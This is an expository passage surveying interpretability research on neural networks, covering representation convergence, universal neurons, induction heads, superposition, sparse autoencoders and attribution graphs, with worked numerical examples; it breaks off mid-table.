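To compare such different models, researchers show photographs to one and the matching captions to the other. One measure, mutual nearest neighbors, finds the *k* photographs that the vision model represents as closest to photograph *i*, and the *k* captions that the language model represents as closest to caption *i*. It then averages the overlap between the two lists over all *n* pairs:

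$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_i^{\text{vision}} \cap N_i^{\text{language}}|}{k}$$

A photograph with three matching neighbors out of ten contributes 0.3. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. CKA rises with the number of neurons in a layer, even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more opportunities to get a high score by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

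The correction shuffles the captions many times, so that they no longer match the photographs, and repeats the entire search each time. The threshold is a score higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones, and only similarity above it counts. If the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.35, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.08.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with accompanying text. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured similarity by mutual nearest neighbors instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs they represent as close together, but not on the overall geometry of their representations.

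You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changed two things at once, since nearest neighbors are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. They built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs into one tree, then counted how many links two models shared. This agreement survived the correction and generally rose with model capacity. When they also required the distances to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened, both locally and globally.

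As of 2026, this is fairly strong evidence that different networks learn similar representations, as long as "similar" means that they represent the same inputs as related. It is much weaker evidence that they learn the same features. Rotating all of a layer's activations would keep every distance and every nearest neighbor the same, but each neuron would respond to something different.

### Shared neurons and features in language models

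Gurnee and colleagues tested single neurons under conditions that should favor universality. They took five copies of GPT-2 with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they searched the other four for the neuron whose activity correlated with it most over 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With tens of thousands of candidates, some high correlations would arise by chance, so they repeated the search on random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the result:

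$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

Here ρ is the correlation with a real neuron of copy *m*, and ρ̄ is the correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and acknowledged that no principle determines the threshold.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in the small GPT-2. This might mean that universal neurons become rarer as models grow, but the researchers had too few models to tell. Dravid and colleagues have since reported such a trend for their Rosetta neurons.

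The few universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet had a neuron that fired mainly for that letter and more weakly for tokens that begin with it. Others responded to a comma just before the current token, to medical text, or to places in Canada.

The copies were more alike in the roles their neurons played. In all five, neurons that raise the probability of a group of related words, such as years, became common after the halfway point of the network. Near the end of the network, neurons that lower such probabilities outnumbered them. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

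This search would miss a feature spread over many neurons, so researchers have also compared the features that sparse autoencoders find. Lan and colleagues (2024) did this for different language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) describes their result as significant alignment. But Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE* that this kind of matching pairs only a minority of the features.

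Some of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders, because two of them can learn different features even from the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and just 30% of the features matched. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that matched across seeds fell from 92% in autoencoders with 512 features to 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. A low match between two language models is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also know how closely autoencoders trained on the same model match.

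Ognev and colleagues avoided matching features between models by training a single list of features for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. On average, the shared list accounted for 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as four separate autoencoders did. Descriptions of the features also carried over from one model to another. The training had not directly aimed for that, but it had rewarded features from one model for reconstructing the activity of the others. The result shows that a common list is possible for these four models, which is all the researchers claim.

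*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) offers a possible reason why neurons match much less well than features do. It found that the features of two small language models with different seeds lined up after a rotation. For example, one network might represent two features as (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the other represents them as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). No neuron in one network then corresponds to a single neuron in the other, but one rotation matches both features. A rotation doesn't change the angles between features, so a good match still requires those angles to be similar in both networks.

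The idea that different networks share features has partial support. The evidence is strongest for early vision and for simple features of text. For other features, current methods are too unstable to measure what share two networks have in common.

### The same algorithm with different parts

Support is weakest for shared circuits, at least if "shared" means having the same connections between the same parts. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks small enough that they could work out the whole algorithm and compare it across training runs.

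The networks learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a set of operations where doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form one such group. Given two rearrangements *a* and *b*, the network had to output the single rearrangement *c* that has the same effect as both together.

Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks turn each element into a matrix ρ, multiply the matrices, and score every possible answer with

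$$\text{score}(c) = \text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the three operations then cancel out.

For example, a network could add two hours, *a* and *b*, on a 12-hour clock by treating each hour as a rotation of 30 degrees and giving each possible answer *c* a score of 2 cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*)). For 5 + 9, the correct answer of 2 o'clock scores 2 cos 360° = 2, and 3 o'clock scores 2 cos 330° ≈ 1.73. But a network could also rotate by 150 degrees per hour. The correct answer would still score 2 cos 1800° = 2, while 3 o'clock would score 2 cos 1650° ≈ −1.73. Both networks would get the right answer by the same method, even though their rotations and their scores for wrong answers can differ.

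The researchers trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and every network used this algorithm. For the rearrangements of five objects, they also trained one design with 50 seeds. These networks differed in which sets of matrices they used and in how many. Most used two sets, but some used more. Simpler matrices were more common on average, but not reliably so.

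The researchers checked their account by removing the product of the more important matrices from one network. Its error measure rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the roughly 4.8 expected from random guessing.

Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence against strong universality and for weak universality, in which networks follow common principles but fill in the details somewhat arbitrarily. They thought a periodic table of the features a network could learn might still be possible, but nobody could use it to predict which ones a particular network had learned. However, the networks were tiny, and their task had several equally exact solutions, which recognizing dogs may not have.

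Work on language models suggests the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked a well-known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The overall algorithm stayed the same during training and across model sizes, even when individual components changed, though larger models used more components.

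*What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code on two programming languages. Both models had circuits for the same concepts, but processed those concepts at different depths and built them up differently from layer to layer. Two models are too few to tell what caused the differences.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison, of attention heads, in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 versions of small GPT-like models, most of them 50 times with different seeds. They matched each head with the one in the same layer of another copy that attended to the most similar words, and scored the similarity from 0 to 1. In one 8-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were the hardest to match, and in deeper layers the less stable heads tended to matter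 more to the model.

The residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to, was considerably more stable than the heads. This fits the evidence that networks can represent inputs similarly while dividing the computation differently among their parts. Heads matched much better in networks trained with a version of weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, so some of the variation may be avoidable.

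A shared algorithm still helps someone who wants to reuse an explanation, because it narrows down what to look for in the next model. But they would have to find the parts again and check that they work as expected, and larger models would have more parts to find.

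## Why did the method not carry over directly to language models?

When Olah and others at Anthropic began to reverse-engineer language models in 2021, they first had to work out how to interpret attention heads and the residual stream, which have no counterpart in InceptionV1. This went fairly well, but the neurons, the part most familiar from vision models, were a bigger obstacle.

### How a transformer differs from an image network

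Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and, at every position, predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

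Each layer in InceptionV1 works on the output of the layer before it, but a transformer layer can use what any earlier layer added to the residual stream. A circuit can therefore connect layer 2 directly to layer 30. Researchers can see how strongly two layers are connected by multiplying the first layer's output weights by the second layer's input weights.

There are two kinds of layer, which alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads, and these move information between positions. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use, a head's output at position *i* is

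$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W x_j$$

where *x*ⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, and the matrix *W* determines what the head copies from there. *A*ᵢⱼ is the share of the head's attention that goes from position *i* to position *j*, and the shares add up to 1. The model calculates these shares anew for every text. This is very different from InceptionV1, where the weight between two places in a patch is the same for every photograph.

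The other kind is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which contains the neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron works much like one in an image network. It takes the stream as input and applies a ReLU, or a smoothed version of one, at the end.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP layers have added their outputs to the stream, so together they have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expected a bottleneck like this to be unusually hard to interpret. The stream also has no natural units to examine. If all its vectors were rotated and the weights adjusted to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect any single dimension to be meaningful.

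### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues began with the simplest transformers they could build, which had one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. (GPT-3 has 96 of each.) A one-layer model has only a single attention layer between the input tokens and the output scores for tokens, so the researchers could multiply the matrices together to get tables that connect tokens directly to tokens. For each head, one table shows which earlier tokens it attends to from the current token, and another shows which next tokens become more likely as a result.

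From these tables, the researchers could read rules such as "if 'keep' came earlier and the current token is 'in', raise the score of 'mind'". They could also find mistakes. A head that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table determines where the head attends and a separate one determines what it predicts. Finding an error like this by reading the weights is close to what the Distill group had hoped for. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compared their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, where the algorithm is known but nobody can hold the contents in their head.

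Two-layer models turned out to contain a more interesting algorithm, in what the researchers named induction heads. Suppose a story has mentioned someone called Dursley, the model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has just reached another "D". The circuit then works like this:

1. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the token just before and adds information about it to the stream. The position of the old "urs" now carries the information that "D" came before it.
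2. At the new "D", an induction head in the second layer attends to positions that came right after an earlier "D". This leads it to the old "urs".
3. The induction head copies "urs" into the prediction and so raises its score as the next token.

The same steps then produce "ley". The second head depends on the first head's output, and the researchers found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

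As a harder test, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also examined the weights with a rough measure of how far a matrix maps tokens onto themselves. All the induction heads scored very high both for matching the current token and for copying the next one, as the explanation required.

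The circuit also exists in much larger models. Neel Nanda, who had worked on this research at Anthropic, told Filan in a 2023 interview that the team had found induction heads in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Olah (2023) says in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that most of a model's induction heads form within a short period of training, which causes a visible bump in the graph of the model's error. So at least one pattern from a toy model carried over to models thousands of times larger, as Olah had hoped motifs would.

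### Why the neurons were harder

MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues had made much less progress on them than on attention heads, and called this a major weakness of their work. They thought that without understanding the MLP layers they could understand even less than the remaining third of a large model, because many attention heads interact with those layers.

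In the attention-only models, researchers did not have to work out what the numbers in the middle of the network mean, because they could multiply the matrices until only tokens were left at both ends. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that this method fails for MLP layers. Each neuron applies a ReLU (or its smoothed equivalent) between the layer's two sets of weights, so the product of those weights does not describe what the layer does. Researchers have to find out what each neuron responds to before they can read the weights, as they did in InceptionV1.

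In language models, it was often unclear what a single neuron represented. Many neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, and the problem seemed more severe than in vision models. For instance, one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

This brought back a problem that Olah and colleagues had described in 2020. If two neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, and a chain of three such neurons has 125 possible paths. Suppose the first neuron responds to both citations and Korean text, and its weight to the second neuron is 0.8. This weight is useful because citations should activate the second neuron's feature for years in brackets. But it also connects Korean text to that feature, and citations to the second neuron's four other meanings.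 Weights from other neurons may cancel these side effects, so a person would have to consider many neurons at the same time to find out which connections the network uses.

InceptionV1 had polysemantic neurons too, including some that responded to both cars and dogs, but enough of its neurons responded to a single feature that researchers could trace whole circuits through them.

### How three features fit into two numbers

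The main explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A small example shows how it works. Suppose that a layer can store only two numbers, but three features would be useful. Each feature can have its own direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the others:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The layer stores the active features by adding up their directions. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and applies a ReLU.

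| Active features | Stored numbers | Readings for the three features | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, the readings for the other two are negative instead of zero, and the ReLU corrects them. When two are active, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and all three readings are zero.

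The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features are rarely active at the same time. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, an active feature coincides with at least one of the other two about 2% of the time (1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02). If each is active half the time, that rises to 75%.

Neither of the stored numbers corresponds to a single feature. The first is 1 when the first feature is active and −0.5 when either of the others is, so someone who examined only that number would see it respond to three unrelated features.

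Larger layers have room for far more features than they have neurons. A layer with *n* neurons has only *n* directions perpendicular to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Features that use almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other only slightly.

### Toy models

The example shows that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. Each network had to compress a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then recover it:

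$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, and *b* is a list of constants. Every feature was zero with some fixed probability, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The researchers also made some features more important than others by weighting errors on them more heavily.

In one experiment, the networks had to fit 20 features into five numbers. The version without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, no matter how rare the features were. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but as the features became rarer, it began to store more than five by using the same numbers for several features.

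Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to fit five features into two numbers. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon. In a pentagon, a feature active at strength 1 makes its two neighbors read about 0.31. The ReLU removes negative errors but not positive ones like these, so the networks also learned slightly negative constants, which reduced them.

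Depending on how important and how rare a feature was, the network left it out, represented it in dimensions shared with other features, or represented it in a dimension of its own. The changes between these arrangements were abrupt. This may explain why real networks have both neurons that respond to a single feature and polysemantic neurons, which respond to several. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, but rare features are more likely to share.

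In a further experiment, small networks computed the absolute values of features held in superposition. The researchers then hypothesized that a real network roughly simulates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. That would be good news for circuit analysis, because the larger network is the one people could read. But the researchers had made up the toy networks' features, and most of the networks only had to reproduce them. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

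### An attempt to train the problem away

If superposition causes the problem, researchers can try to recover the hidden features afterward, as they later did with sparse autoencoders, or try to train models that have less superposition in the first place. A few months before the toy models, the *Softmax Linear Units* team had tried the second option on language models of up to 50 billion parameters. They replaced the function that each MLP layer applies to its neurons with

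$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest numbers get by far the largest shares. Multiplying each activation by its share turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so strong neurons suppress weak ones. A feature that has a neuron to itself, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favor features that have their own neurons.

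On its own, the change made neurons seem much easier to read, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, recovered the lost performance.

To measure readability, "Softmax Linear Units" compared SoLU models with ordinary models at five sizes. It sampled 60 random neurons from each of these ten models and 60 from a model with only the extra LayerNorm, for a total of 660. Three of the researchers judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 pieces of text that strongly activated it, and counted it as readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

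In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of readable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. This increase matters more for circuits than for single neurons. If readable neurons are scattered at random, the chance that all four neurons in a chain are readable rises from 1.5% (0.35⁴) to 13% (0.6⁴).

The largest model, with 64 layers, gained much less, from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, the difference is about five neurons, which could easily be chance. The researchers did not know why the benefit shrank. One suggestion was that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a person can't identify in two minutes.

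The new models did let the researchers study neurons they had previously made almost no progress on, especially in early layers. They found three neurons that respond to the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and another that responds to numbers only when they give a count of people.

But the LayerNorm had a serious drawback. The new function shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, but if no stronger feature is present, the LayerNorm enlarges it again. The researchers suspected that this let the models keep features in superposition, in small activations that were easy to overlook. One of them informally sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words.

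The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure too. It covers only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, and they had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning in those texts would have one clear meaning in general. Further experiments made this seem less likely, particularly for models designed to make strong activations easy to interpret. The 60% figure therefore probably overestimates how many neurons have a single meaning. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found a similar problem in image models, where people did much worse on photographs with only slightly less extreme activations.

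The experiment may be more valuable as evidence about why the method did not carry over. Performance fell when the researchers made superposition harder and recovered when they made it possible again, as one would expect if models depend on it. They called this the first real evidence for the hypothesis, though only circumstantial.

### Rare features in language

Olah said in the 2023 talk that transformers have much more superposition than vision models. He suspected two causes, and the first was how rarely the features of language occur. A single photograph may contain a great many vertical edges. Many language models know who Olah is, but he guessed that his name comes up perhaps once in 100 million tokens or once in a billion, and thought that even this was probably too often. If two unrelated features each occur once in 100 million tokens, they coincide by chance about once in 10¹⁶ tokens,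 so it costs a model almost nothing to store them in overlapping directions. (Related features, such as the names of two colleagues, would coincide more often.)

The second cause was the number of features worth learning. Olah thought that if a model's possible features were ranked by how much each would improve its predictions, their value would fall off steeply in an image classifier and much more slowly in a language model, which has far more concepts to cover. A language model would then have many features that are useful enough to store but not useful enough to get a whole neuron each. This fits his observation that the clean neurons in language models tend to respond to common things, such as the phrase "would not".

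The explanation is plausible and agrees with the toy models, but Olah offered it as his current theory and had not measured either quantity. Neurons in language models may also be more useful than this explanation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. A neuron that has several meanings across all text can still play an identifiable part in one answer.

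### How far the group had foreseen this

The Distill group had already identified this problem by 2020, when Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda" and warned that the rest of their essay might be too optimistic. They also knew that a layer has room for exponentially many almost perpendicular directions, and they proposed both of the remedies that researchers later tried.

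A year later, Olah asked whether networks become less polysemantic as they grow, and whether sparser activations would help. *Softmax Linear Units* gave partial answers to both. Ordinary models had about the same share of readable neurons with 1 layer as with 64. Sparser activations helped, but also hid some features.

The group did not foresee how much worse the problem would be in language models. In 2020 they wrote that thousands of hours of study had led them to believe that neurons, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable. Language models don't contradict this claim, because it allows for directions. But almost all those hours had gone into vision models, and the claim would have made someone who planned to interpret a language model neuron by neuron too optimistic.

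In 2021 Olah described scale as the main weakness of the circuits approach and polysemantic neurons as "another major challenge". By 2023 he was more optimistic about scale and very worried about superposition. He said that until researchers could separate the features, a model might always contain a rare one that made it behave in a completely unexpected way.

Superposition had also been an obstacle to Olah's ideas for dealing with scale. He had hoped that large models would divide into specialized parts, as the branches of InceptionV1 do, but he reported in the talk that his team did not see this in language models. He guessed that the structure was there but that superposition had folded unrelated parts of the network on top of each other. Nobody could check this guess without first separating the features. He thought it was hard even to start working on scale while researchers had no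 access to the units they wanted to understand.

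## How far have newer methods taken circuit analysis?

To trace circuits in language models, researchers first needed a way to separate features that share neurons. From 2023 the most popular method was the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activity of one layer. Its encoder turns that activity, *x*, into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activity from the list:

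$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each *d*ᵢ is a direction in the layer, and researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make this loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much it counts. (Fixing the length of every direction at 1 stops training from escaping the penalty with tiny strengths and very long directions.)

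In the earlier example, a layer stores three features in two numbers, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the layer's activity is (1, 0), the autoencoder could describe it as the first feature at strength 1, or as the first feature at 1.5 and the other two at 0.5 each, because the extra amounts cancel. Both descriptions rebuild the activity exactly. But if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for using one feature and 0.25 for using all three, so training favors the simpler description. The penalty also leads the autoencoder to make features a little too weak. At strength 0.95, the squared error plus the penalty is 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0975, slightly less than the 0.1 for the exact answer.

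### Dictionaries for language models

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had 512 to about 131,000 features, and they mostly studied one with 4,096. On a 14-point scale of how well a single explanation fit, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. A year later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* used dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in everyday use.

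But these dictionaries leave a lot out. Researchers can measure how much by replacing a layer's activity with the autoencoder's version and checking how much worse the model performs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature dictionary predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. In the small GPT-2, dictionaries trained on general text reduced performance by 40%, and those trained on text from a specific task reduced it by 10%.

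A larger dictionary reduces the error but also changes the features. A "cats" feature may split into separate features for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons. In the extreme case, the dictionary would have one entry for every example and explain nothing. A feature for words beginning with "e" may also stop firing on "elephant" once that word has its own feature, because training favors fewer active features. The training text also affects which features appear. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one.

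Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoder features were useful in practice by using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). A linear probe, a single weighted sum of a layer's activity fitted to labeled examples, did better than classifiers built from the features, especially on kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then made autoencoders a lower priority.

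That result counts seriously against using autoencoders to monitor a known problem. It counts less against using them for exploration, because a probe can only find what someone has already thought to label. Work on dictionaries has continued, and Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* called them a valuable tool and described a new kind.

### Back to InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton used sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that the Distill group knew best. The autoencoders had two to eight features per neuron. Gorton examined photographs from ten evenly spaced levels of each feature's activation, to avoid judging features only by their strongest responses.

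Some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors, which supports the group's original account of those neurons. Others detected curves at angles that no single neuron covered. The group had also noticed "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles. Gorton split one of them, neuron 359 in mixed3b, into three main features: two ordinary curve detectors and a third that was still a double curve. As Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the ordinary curve detectors became stronger and the double curve became weaker. Another neuron, which the group had been unable to classify, split into detectors of brightness gradients, color contrasts and more complex stripes.

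The claim to understand early vision was right about many individual neurons, but the list of features was incomplete even for the most carefully studied family. Gorton presented these results as examples and did not try to show how common such cases are. The double curve test is also less decisive than it looks, because the penalty influences how the autoencoder divides a neuron into features.

Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches of the network, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. Later experiments on the whole mixed3b layer showed that many features spread across branches. Even the most specialized features had only about 80% of their positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch, though curve detectors were still among the most concentrated there. Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) ends by calling for automated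 methods, because researchers still lacked an overall understanding of InceptionV1.

Researchers have also applied dictionary learning to vision transformers. The 2025 study that found a curve circuit in one of these networks used autoencoders to extract about 6,600 features across all the network's layers. Colin and colleagues' 2026 tests with human participants used features from six vision transformers.

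*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, offers a more radical reassessment. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition in 2020, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now argues that this was a misreading, because no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. It was the only such circuit the group had shown, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

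Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, blames the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 on its design. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones, different neurons responded to different kinds. These results count against the idea that small networks pack unrelated features together for lack of space, since the smallest version should then have been the hardest to interpret.

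This is strong evidence that an image classifier can work well without tangled neurons, but it is less conclusive about the original network. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least readable neurons, which grew into related things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that a neuron known for responding to cars and cats responds to a V shape that both share. But people can often find some link between two things after the fact, and a neuron for curves at two opposing angles still looks like two features. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

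### Attribution graphs

A dictionary describes one layer's activity but not the circuits that connect its features to those of other layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the activity it receives, so its features can replace the layer's neurons. In their version, a feature can also contribute directly to the output of later MLP layers.

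The researchers then built an attribution graph, a diagram of how features combined to produce one answer:

1. Run the original model on a prompt and record where each attention head attends.
2. Replace the neurons with transcoder features, keep the attention as recorded, and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. For each pair of connected features, multiply the earlier one's activation by the weight between them. Because the attention is fixed, these contributions simply add up.
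4. Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the answer, and group similar features together.

Step 3 is the calculation the Distill group had used to show that a neuron responded to curves rather than clocks. For a feature *t*, the total input is

$$z_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + \text{error terms and constants}$$

where *a*ₛ is the activation of an earlier feature and *w* is the weight for this prompt.

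In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with about 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", as expected if it finds the state first and then the capital.

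This was much closer to the work on InceptionV1 than any earlier research on a model of that size. But the researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Without the error terms, a model running on transcoder features predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the method also doesn't fully explain attention. The graph shows that a head moved information from "Dallas" to a later word, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". Later work has made some progress on this.

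An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. The weights between features across all prompts are so noisy that researchers need a specific prompt to get a clean circuit. The Dallas graph does not show when else the model uses the same steps, or what the model does when those steps conflict with something else. The Distill group, by contrast, could read the curve circuit without choosing an example first.

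### Training models with very few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get circuits of the older kind by changing the model. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections and it was hard for the model to spread a feature across many neurons.

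They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, by freezing as many of the other parts as possible at their average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. They were also necessary, since removing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

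One circuit closes quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. An early neuron fires for either kind of opening mark. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text ends, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The complete circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. Its main parts have a total of only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could plausibly find the circuit just by reading the weights.

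Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector over all the text so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is above a threshold. An invented example shows the weakness of this method. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket (right) |
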